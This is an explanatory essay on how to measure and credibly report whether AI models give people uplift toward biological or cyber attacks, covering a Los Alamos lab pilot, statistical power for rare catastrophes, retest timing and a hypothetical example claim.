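*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The laboratory published the paper in December 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each person could make two attempts.

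| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The risk ratio is 3 on the first outcome, 1.3 on the second and 1.5 on the third. None of these differences is significant, and with five people per group, only a gap of at least four people would have been significant. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the later results don't show what participants could do by themselves.

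While watching early trials, the researchers saw that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly gave instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Volunteers found this version distracting. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the problem, although its long answers slowed people down. If they had run a large trial with the first version and found no uplift, the result might have reflected a fault that changing the model could remove.

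The pilot's report goes further and argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. But random assignment and large groups are meant to deal with that variation. Without some statistical upper limit on uplift, nobody can say how much a study has ruled out. The guidelines ask for observational evidence, such as chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, alongside the main test. This evidence is especially useful for judging whether a finding of no difference will last.

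The pilot's report also recommends dividing a task so that people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. Researchers can then see whether AI helps with late steps that few novices would otherwise reach. They would still need some participants to work straight through, since succeeding at separate parts is easier than completing the whole task. The report also suggests adding obstacles that people without AI would struggle to diagnose, but this is riskier because a test built around the control group's weaknesses could exaggerate uplift.

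### Catastrophes that no trial can observe

For the worst attacks, researchers can't measure the harm itself. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, from 0.1% to 0.2%. That would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. But the chance of seeing no such attack over ten years would fall only from 99% to 98%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence about whether AI had made a difference.

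A rule that looks only for large absolute changes will miss this sort of increase. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues asked two panels of experts how likely each plan was to cause mass casualties. For biological plans made with the model, the lowest of the panels' average estimates was 2.6%. The rule required a rise of ten percentage points. On that particular estimate, the model could not have met the rule even if the figure without it had been 0.1%, which would have made the increase 26-fold. (Other measures, such as the accuracy of a plan, could still have triggered it.)

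Measuring a ratio, by contrast, takes very large samples when success is rare. If one person in 1,000 succeeds unaided, ruling out a doubling of that rate takes about 16,000 people per group, even if the observed rates are equal.

Researchers can sometimes set an upper limit on AI's contribution without a control group. If none of 300 people with AI completes a harmless stand-in for the attack, the true success rate is probably below 1%. If the real attack requires the same skills and more, similar people with AI presumably have less than a 1% chance of completing it, and AI can't have added more than that. Whether this limit is reassuring depends on the number of attackers. At a 1% success rate, the expected number of successes is 0.2 among 20 attackers but 100 among 10,000. The argument fails if attackers have more time, better tools or more practice than the volunteers had.

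### How long the finding lasts

A trial tests particular models, and developers may replace them before it ends. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. This would take few resources, but their table contains only nine ratios, from different tasks, which is far too few to fit the formula reliably.

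Luca Righetti, in his post for METR, would accept gaps of several months between trials only if developers can reverse their release decisions. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a claim about one needs a wider margin of safety from the start. Changes other than new models can also make a finding outdated, as when RAND's retest with an agent superseded its result with chatbots.

### What a credible claim states

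*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, when they chose those thresholds, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For uplift studies, it also asks them to state what the study lacks the power to show.

Suppose a company announces that its new model "gives novice hackers no significant uplift". The table lists what the company would need to state, with invented details.

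| Item | Hypothetical claim |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker | Adults with no security training, working alone |
| AI and mode of use | The new model, run as an agent with its safeguards off |
| Baseline | Internet search, with chatbots and AI-written answers blocked |
| Main outcome | Breaking into a practice network within 20 hours: 16 of 320 people in each group |
| Secondary outcome | Reaching the third of six steps: 96 of 320 with AI, 64 of 320 without |
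| Largest effect ruled out | A doubling of the main outcome (95% interval 0.51 to 1.97), a limit set before the trial |
| Retest after | June 1, 2027, or sooner if the model or its tools change |

The announcement is accurate for the main outcome but wrong for the secondary one, because the share of people who got halfway was 50% higher with AI, a significant difference. The company could fairly say that its agent did not double the share of untrained adults who broke into the network within 20 hours, though it helped more of them get halfway. It couldn't extend that to skilled hackers or to people who keep trying for a month. It also couldn't say that the effect on the number of break-ins would be small. The interval for the difference in success rates reaches 3.4 percentage points, so the result is compatible with about 340 additional break-ins if 10,000 untrained adults tried.
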